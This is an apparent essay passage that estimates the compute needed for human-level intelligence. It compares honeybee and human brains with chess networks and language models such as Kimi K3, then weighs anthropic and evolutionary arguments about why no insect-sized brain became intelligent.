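Such networks play about as well as a human master on a single pass, without looking ahead. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because ratings depend so much on the opponents. One network rated 2,895 against people in fast online games but 2,299 against other programs, and nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow pace of classical chess. To play much better than any person, a program also needs search, which means using the network to judge hundreds of possible positions before each move. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*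 reports a tournament in which an older Leela network rated 2,292 on a single pass and 2,858 with 400 simulated continuations per move. With that gap, the stronger side should win about 96% of the points.

One pass of the *Chessformer* network, spread over a three-minute move, averages 84 million FLOP/s, slightly below the lowest estimate for a bee. With 600 passes per move, the average is 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, well within the bee's range of 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup>. So Christiano was right about the compute, though "very much smaller" describes AlphaZero's network better than the newest one.

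So a bee probably has enough compute to play excellent chess, and something else must explain why it can't. This is a case where we can't infer how much compute a task needs from an insect's failure to do it.

Chess is only one skill, however, and its board and rules never change, so every parameter can serve the same narrow purpose. Monroe and colleagues also trained networks to predict which move a human player would choose. Their 5-million-parameter version was right 55.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The language model is 35,000 times as large and slightly worse at this task, but it can also summarize a contract or write a program. The chess networks don't show how small a network with that range of skills could be.

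They also needed a lot of training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an earlier version trained on 500 million games of about 200 positions each. A network of roughly 100 million parameters had generated the games by playing against itself, examining about 600 positions before each move. That comes to some 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> evaluations and 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A human brain performing 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure, would take 25 years to do as many. Producing a player that runs on an insect's compute therefore took about as much compute as a person uses in growing up.

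### A language model between the bee and the brain

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a better test because it works across many subjects. Its size is public because anyone can download it, whereas the companies behind the leading closed models keep their models' sizes secret. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on a test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. Stronger models have come out since, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months.

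The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the model 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). The rest stay idle because the network consists largely of separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only 16 of 896. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

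The speed depends on the hardware. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists companies that run the model at 7 to 150 tokens per second. A typical speed is about 77, the speed Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports for the model's successor. The table also includes a smaller model, which has 16 billion active parameters when writing. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes it as matching the leading closed models on most benchmarks.

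| | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Honeybee | 10<sup>8</sup>–10<sup>12</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 77 tokens per second | 2.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Kimi K3 at 7 tokens per second | 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Kimi K3 at 77 tokens per second | 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Kimi K3 at 150 tokens per second | 3.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Human | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> |

(The formula leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text. In DeepSeek's model this adds little, since lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the operations per token by only a quarter.)

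The wide ranges make the models look closer to a bee than they are. The assumptions that put a person at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s put a bee at only 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup>. On those assumptions, Kimi K3 at its typical speed uses about a sixtieth of a person's running compute and at least 1,600 times a bee's. DeepSeek's model uses about a four-hundredth of a person's and at least 250 times a bee's.

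These figures are an upper bound on the compute that human-level intelligence needs only if the models have human-level intelligence, which is debatable. Kimi K3 can recall more facts than any person. But it met only 51% of the graders' criteria in the office test, and its parameters stay fixed while it works, so it keeps what it learns from a task only as text it can read again. If a somewhat better model of the same size would qualify, about 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s is enough. That is close to Byrnes's estimate and far below what forecasters expected in early 2023. The median forecast of 108 people on the website Metaculus was then that an AI on a par with humans would still need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s five years after someone first built one. That is almost 20,000 times Kimi K3's figure.

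### What operations per second leave out

A model that uses little compute per second can still use a lot in total if it reasons at length before it answers. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per office task on average. Writing continuously for an hour at 77 tokens per second produces 277,000 tokens and takes 5.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which a brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would perform in about a minute. The model also has to process the files it reads. If it read ten times as many tokens as it wrote, the total would equal between ten and eleven minutes of the brain's compute. A person would probably need hours for such a task, so the model still seems to use less compute than a brain even when it reasons at length.

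Sixty copies of Kimi K3 working on one problem use about as much compute as one human brain. If the answer depends on all sixty, counting only one copy understates the compute used to produce it.

Memory makes a bigger difference to the hardware needed. At four bits per parameter, a format that some providers use, Kimi K3 fills 1,400 gigabytes. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate can perform enough operations per second for five copies of the model, but its memory holds less than a fiftieth of one copy. Each token also requires reading 52 gigabytes of active parameters. At 77 tokens per second, that is 4,000 gigabytes a second, four times what the card can read. Data centres make this affordable by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters helps produce many answers. This supports Cannell's view that memory, more than arithmetic, limits how small a machine that runs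 a mind can be.

A model also needs working memory. DeepSeek has cut the data its models keep in fast memory to 890 bytes per token of text, a 437-fold reduction since its first model. A text of a million tokens still takes 890 megabytes, while a bee's billion synapses could hold 125 megabytes if each stored one bit.

### Parameters and synapses

The 2023 forum post *gpt 175bee* jokingly introduced the bee as a unit of size equal to one billion parameters. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is 175 bees, about the same as a hedgehog, and a commenter estimated the human neocortex at 140,000 bees. On this scale Kimi K3 is 2,800 bees, a fiftieth of a neocortex, and it uses 104 bees' worth of parameters to process each token.

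The bee is a less reliable unit than it looks. The post counted only the bee's main learning centres, which have about 140,000 neurons, and gave each neuron the human figure of 7,000 synapses. At the fruit fly's rate of about 900 synapses per neuron, those centres would have about 130 million synapses, and GPT-3 would equal nearly 1,400 bees.

A parameter and a synapse may not be equivalent either. An average parameter in Kimi K3 is used for about three tokens per second, while an average human synapse receives at most one spike per second. One commenter on the post guessed that language models get 10 to 100 times as much out of each parameter as the brain gets out of each synapse, at least when developers train them for a very long time.

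DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. A person taking in four tokens a second without sleeping would need over 350,000 years to get through that much. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so this first stage of training used roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would take almost 140 years to perform. The model therefore used more compute in training than a person uses in a lifetime, though it needs only a small fraction of a person's compute to run. This is some evidence that longer training can reduce the running compute a model needs.

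### Shrinking networks

The price of an AI ability can fall faster than the compute it needs. Prices also fall when chips improve, when companies use lower-precision arithmetic or serve more users at once, and when competition cuts profits. DeepSeek's new model is cheaper to run partly because it needs about an eighth as much long-term storage for saved intermediate results as the previous Flash model, but it uses slightly more active parameters to generate text.

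Published network sizes are a better guide to compute. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4-Flash base model, with 13 billion active parameters, beats an older model with 37 billion on a wide range of tests. The V4.1-Flash base model roughly matched V4-Pro, the largest in the series, with a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. Each step cut the compute needed to run a model with similar scores by a factor of about three or four.

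Comparisons between chess systems can easily exaggerate reductions in compute. The *Chessformer* network plays at least as well with one pass as a 2024 system that used 56 times as many operations. But the older system ran a pass for each of about 20 legal moves to evaluate the resulting position, whereas the new one picks a move directly. Per pass, the reduction is less than threefold. Part of it comes from building the geometry of the board into the network, and there may be no equally simple trick for general intelligence.

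Some networks that solve reasoning puzzles have fewer parameters than a fruit fly's brain has synapses. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes one with 7 million parameters, about a nineteenth of the fly's synapse count. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, which require working out the rule behind a few coloured grids, and beat most language models of the time. The network runs repeatedly to improve its answer, so it makes up for having few parameters by performing more operations. But it can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on.

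High scores on a narrow test can also overstate a system's broader ability. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of a chess network only on puzzles. That copy made the study's largest gains in puzzle solving but lost about 260 rating points in games. A small language model that matches a large one on a benchmark may likewise do worse on tasks the benchmark doesn't cover.

### Why the best models are still large

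The most capable open models tend to be the biggest. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), calls the model the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters and says Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months. When DeepSeek released its V4 series, V4-Pro was both the largest and the strongest model in the series.

Commercial pressure favors smaller networks of equal ability, much as natural selection favors smaller brains of equal ability. Companies pay for chips and electricity, so they would gladly sell the same ability from a network a thousandth of the size. They can also make changes that evolution couldn't, so their failure to shrink the best models that far is partly independent of the evidence from evolution. But they have searched for only a few years, mostly among variants of one design, and they often use efficiency gains to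 make a model more capable instead of smaller. *Kimi K3* reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over the previous generation, but Moonshot still built a bigger network.

Small models especially lack broad knowledge. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches the best open models at mathematics and competitive programming, but it trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. It does so even with 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a kind of lookup table. It takes little compute to run because it uses very few of these parameters at a time. An insect-sized network would store few facts as well as perform few operations, and a better method of reasoning couldn't supply the facts it hadn't stored.

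Many small models also owe their abilities to larger ones through distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger system instead of learning only from raw data. The *Chessformer* network learned from games in which another network had searched hundreds of positions per move. The developers of Stockfish 19, the 2026 version of a program that usually wins computer chess championships, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had scored. DeepSeek used distillation in the last stage of training V4.1-Flash.

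Distillation can reduce the memory a model needs without reducing the compute needed to run it. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes a teacher model with 30.5 billion parameters, 3.3 billion of them active for each token, and a student model with 3.3 billion in total. The student needs about a ninth of the memory, but because all its parameters are active, it performs about as many operations per token as the teacher.

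The teacher model's compute counts as part of the compute used to train the student, but the student runs without the teacher. If a small student had human-level intelligence, the compute used to run it would be a fair upper bound on the running compute such intelligence needs, however large the teacher was. Evolution had no comparable way to fit a large brain's abilities into a small one. A bee can learn a skill from a nestmate, but it can't learn from billions of examples of a larger animal's decisions.

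Language models with about 3 billion parameters, only three times a bee's synapse count, write fluent text. At the pace of human speech, three or four tokens per second, such a model needs about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s, which is within the bee's range. So the 2020 remark that insects would already have language if large brains were not very important for it looks wrong about the compute needed to use language, though these models learned language from text that people with large brains wrote. These small models still know much less and reason much worse than models the size of Kimi K3.

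## How far the observation should move an estimate

As far as anyone knows, no insect-sized brain has ever had human-level intelligence. How much this should change an estimate depends on how likely evolution was to miss such a brain if one is possible. Under the insect-scale hypothesis, some design could run human-level intelligence on no more compute than an insect's brain uses. Under the brain-scale hypothesis, every design needs roughly as much as a human brain uses.

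If the brain-scale hypothesis is true, clever insects are bound to be absent. If the insect-scale hypothesis is true, evolution might have missed them anyway, with a probability we can call q. The odds in favour of the brain-scale hypothesis then change by a simple rule:

odds after the observation = odds before × 1/q

Someone who starts with even odds and puts q at one half should end up at two to one for brain scale.

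A small intelligent brain evolves only if real neurons could run the design, the brain would increase an animal's number of surviving offspring, and selection could reach it by small changes. If the probability of each condition is estimated assuming the earlier ones hold, q is 1 minus the product of the three probabilities. The table shows one case favourable to the argument and one sceptical case.

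| | Favourable case | Sceptical case |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons could implement it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| It would pay | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Selection could reach it | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All three together | 0.576 | 0.045 |
| q | 0.424 | 0.955 |
| Factor (1/q) | 2.4 | 1.05 |

None of these numbers is a measurement. Someone who accepts most of the argument's premises would choose the favourable ones, and someone impressed by insects' short lives and by how little a local search can reach would choose the sceptical ones. The table shows that a large factor is hard to get. Even if all three chances were 0.95, the factor would be only 7. If any one of them is 0.1, the factor can't exceed 1.11, however high the other two are.

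### Many lineages with the same neurons

Beetles, bees, ants and flies have evolved separately for a long time, so perhaps each should count as a separate attempt. If n lineages are independent and each misses human-level intelligence with probability q, they all miss it with probability q<sup>n</sup>, so the factor by which the observation should move an estimate grows quickly with n.

But they aren't independent. Whether neurons can run such a design may well be a single fact about neurons, in which case every lineage fails if the answer is no. Suppose the lineages share that chance, c, and differ only in whether the brain would pay and whether selection could reach it, which have a combined chance of s in each lineage. Then

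q = (1 − c) + c × (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>

| Lineages | Sceptical, independent | Sceptical, shared neurons | Favourable, independent | Favourable, shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 13 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 5,300 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.0 | 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5.0 |

With shared neurons, the factor never exceeds 1/(1 − c), however many species we include. This limit is 2 in the sceptical case and 5 in the favourable one.

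Lineages also share ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, discuss this problem for evolution's successes. Octopuses and crows became clever separately, but both descend, as we do, from a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and already had a simple nervous system. Some obscure feature of that animal may have been essential to all the later successes. Eyes are a known example. People, octopuses and fruit flies have very differently built eyes, but all use proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had.

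Shulman and Bostrom describe a possible dead end in which the first kind of nervous system to arise fills the available niches and keeps out a kind with more potential. If insects inherited such a nervous system, none of them could have evolved human-level intelligence, and the failure of many insect species to do so is little more evidence than the failure of one.

### A brain a tenth the size of ours

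The evidence may be stronger when the reduction in brain size is less extreme. A tenth of a human brain is 8.6 billion neurons, between a macaque's total and a baboon's. An equally capable brain of that size would have saved human ancestors around 400 kcal a day, so selection would almost certainly have favored it. Each neuron would also need to do only ten times as much useful work as ours do, instead of the 86,000 times as much needed in an insect-sized brain.

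Suppose we raise the chance that it would improve fitness to 0.95 in both cases, and the chance that neurons could implement it to 0.95 in the favourable case and 0.8 in the sceptical one. If the chance that selection could reach it stays at 0.8 and 0.3, the factors are 3.6 and 1.3. Leaving that last chance unchanged may be too generous, because human ancestors had far less time and far smaller populations than insects did, although they started from a brain that was already intelligent.

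Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, use the argument from evolution at this scale. The chip company Cerebras had estimated the cost of training a network as large as the human brain, assuming that nine-tenths of the connections could be left out without any loss. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders object that if leaving them out did no harm, the human brain would already be built that way. This objection is reasonable against a claim about brains but weaker against a claim about chips. They seem to accept this themselves, since they also give a 40% chance that human-level AI will need less than a tenth of the brain's compute.

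The absence of a tenth-size brain with human-level intelligence also counts against the insect-scale hypothesis. If an insect's worth of compute were enough, 8.6 billion neurons would be far more than enough, and evolution would have had many more workable designs to find. So the factor against the insect-scale hypothesis should be at least as large as the factor against a tenth-size brain being enough. Multiplying the two factors would be a mistake, though, because a single missing evolutionary route could explain both absences.

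The observation becomes doubtful for a brain half the size of ours, because people's cortical neuron counts seem to vary about twofold, so some people may be close to having such a brain.

### What observers are bound to see

Shulman and Bostrom examine a different argument, that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. They point out an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, every civilization that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence.

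This weakens the evolutionary-cost argument in one respect. Our own existence is poor evidence that selection usually finds intelligence when it is possible, so it can't justify a high value for the third chance in the table. Other evidence doesn't clearly support a high value either. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues that separate lineages do not tend to evolve human-like intelligence. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), which accounts for the selection effect, finds odds of only 3:2 in favour of intelligence being rare. If even animals with plenty of neurons seldom evolve human-level intelligence, we should expect insects not to evolve it, whether or not they have enough neurons.

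Our existence didn't require crows or octopuses to become clever, so despite the selection effect, their abilities are fair evidence that natural selection can produce at least moderate intelligence. At first sight, our existence didn't require insects to stay simple either.

The exception is that the first species to reach human-level intelligence may prevent others from doing so. Shulman and Bostrom note that people have already caused many extinctions, including those of all other hominids. If an insect species had reached human-level intelligence 100 million years ago, we might never have evolved. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* makes a similar point about visitors from other planets, arguing that someone with your memories can exist only if no other intelligent species disturbed the evolution of yours. If earlier intelligent insects would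 have prevented humans from evolving, any human who looked for them would be certain to find none.

Whether this cancels the evidence depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random draw from all observers in some reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are ten people (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If the reference class is everyone in the rooms, self-sampling alone makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Adding self-indication brings the odds back to even.

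To apply this to insects, imagine 100 planets on which a large-brained species would become intelligent if nothing stopped it. Suppose that, if the insect-scale hypothesis is true, intelligent insects evolve first on ten of these planets and always prevent the large-brained species from becoming intelligent. Then q is 0.9.

- With self-indication, we compare 100 planets that have observers like us with 90. The factor is 1.1, the same as 1/q.
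- With self-sampling among large-brained observers only, everyone in the class sees no intelligent insects on either hypothesis. The factor is 1, so the observation is worthless.
- With self-sampling among all intelligent observers, the insects count too. If each of their planets holds a thousand times as many observers as one of ours, fewer than 1% of observers have large brains on the insect-scale hypothesis, and the factor is about 110.

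So pre-emption can erase the evidence, leave it unchanged or make it much stronger. Self-indication gives the most ordinary answer here but has awkward consequences elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom explain that anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one. If intelligent insects would not have prevented us from evolving, most of this difficulty disappears and the plain factor of 1/q is a fair guide.

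### An argument from our own size

The factor of 110 comes from the idea that small creatures are numerous. *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (Simpson, 2015) builds an argument on the same idea. Small animals live at higher densities because each needs less energy, and they have shorter lives, so more individuals exist over a given period. Simpson estimates that the number of observers a species produces is inversely proportional to body mass. A random intelligent observer should therefore expect to belong to one of the smaller intelligent species. From our weight of about 70 kilograms, Simpson infers that the median intelligent species in the universe weighs 314 kilograms and that 95% weigh more than 25 kilograms.

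By the same rule, an intelligent species that weighed a tenth of a gram, like a bee, would produce 700,000 times as many observers as one of our weight. If even one intelligent species in 700,000 were that small, about half of all observers would be bee-sized. Our much larger size would then be evidence that such species are extremely rare everywhere, not only on Earth.

Ruhmkorff and Jiang, in *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, accept the direction of this inference but reject the numbers. They object that the link between body mass and population density fits human hunter-gatherers, while the argument depends on our large modern population. Applied to today's density, the same link would predict that a person weighs about 170 grams. They also object that the result depends on an arbitrary limit on how much intelligent species vary in size, and that farming, diet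 and medicine may affect population more than body size does. Still, they conclude that there are probably few very small, vegan, space-faring species, because otherwise we would likely belong to one.

A parallel argument shows how much depends on the reference class. Pruss (2017), in *An argument that insects are not conscious*, notes that there are at least about a billion insects for each person. If insects were conscious, and each of us should reason as if we were a randomly chosen conscious being, it would be astonishing not to be an insect. Pruss doesn't think this is a good argument for denying that insects are conscious, but also worries that it is ad hoc to restrict the class to intelligent observers. Simpson's argument needs a restriction of that kind, and it treats each of us as randomly drawn from the class, although no such draw took place.

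Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that small intelligent species are rare. They could be rare because a small brain can't be intelligent or because evolution almost never produces one that is, and we can't tell which from our own size.

### Why the upper bound is firmer

One working example establishes an upper bound. Human brains exist, so human-level intelligence needs no more compute than a human brain uses. A lower bound has to hold for every possible design, including those that neither evolution nor people have tried. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) makes this point about the brain's energy use, calling it "merely a proof of existence" and adding that far more or far less efficient systems might do the same tasks.

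The human brain's existence is stronger evidence about the compute intelligence needs than the absence of a smaller brain that is equally intelligent. For example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their probability for the compute that AI will need evenly over ten outcomes, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. Their forecast for 2043 now looks much too pessimistic, but the even spread is still a convenient starting point. Five of the ten outcomes lie above one brain, and the human brain's existence rules out all five as the least compute that any design needs. The absence of a tenth-size brain with human-level intelligence then divides the odds that this minimum is below a tenth of a brain by 1.3 or 3.6.

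| Least compute needed, as a share of a human brain's | Starting probability | After the upper bound | After the missing small brains, sceptical | After the missing small brains, favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1/10 to 1 | 10% | 20% | 24% | 47% |
| 1/100,000 to 1/10 | 30% | 60% | 57% | 39% |
| 1/100,000 or less | 10% | 20% | 19% | 13% |

The bottom row is roughly a bee's share. Treating the absence of insects with human-level intelligence as entirely separate evidence would lower its probability to about 6% in the favourable case, which is still far from ruling it out.

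A new example could also overturn the lower bound. Kimi K3 uses about a sixtieth of a brain's compute, by Carlsmith's central estimate. If a model of that size had human-level intelligence, the probability in the row for 1/10 to 1 would fall to zero, even though the absence of small brains that intelligent had raised that row more than any other.

The upper bound of one human brain is firm only when we measure compute in brains, because estimates of the brain's FLOP/s differ greatly. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the brain performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Their estimate is higher because they count far more computation in each neuron and include the times when the neuron isn't firing.
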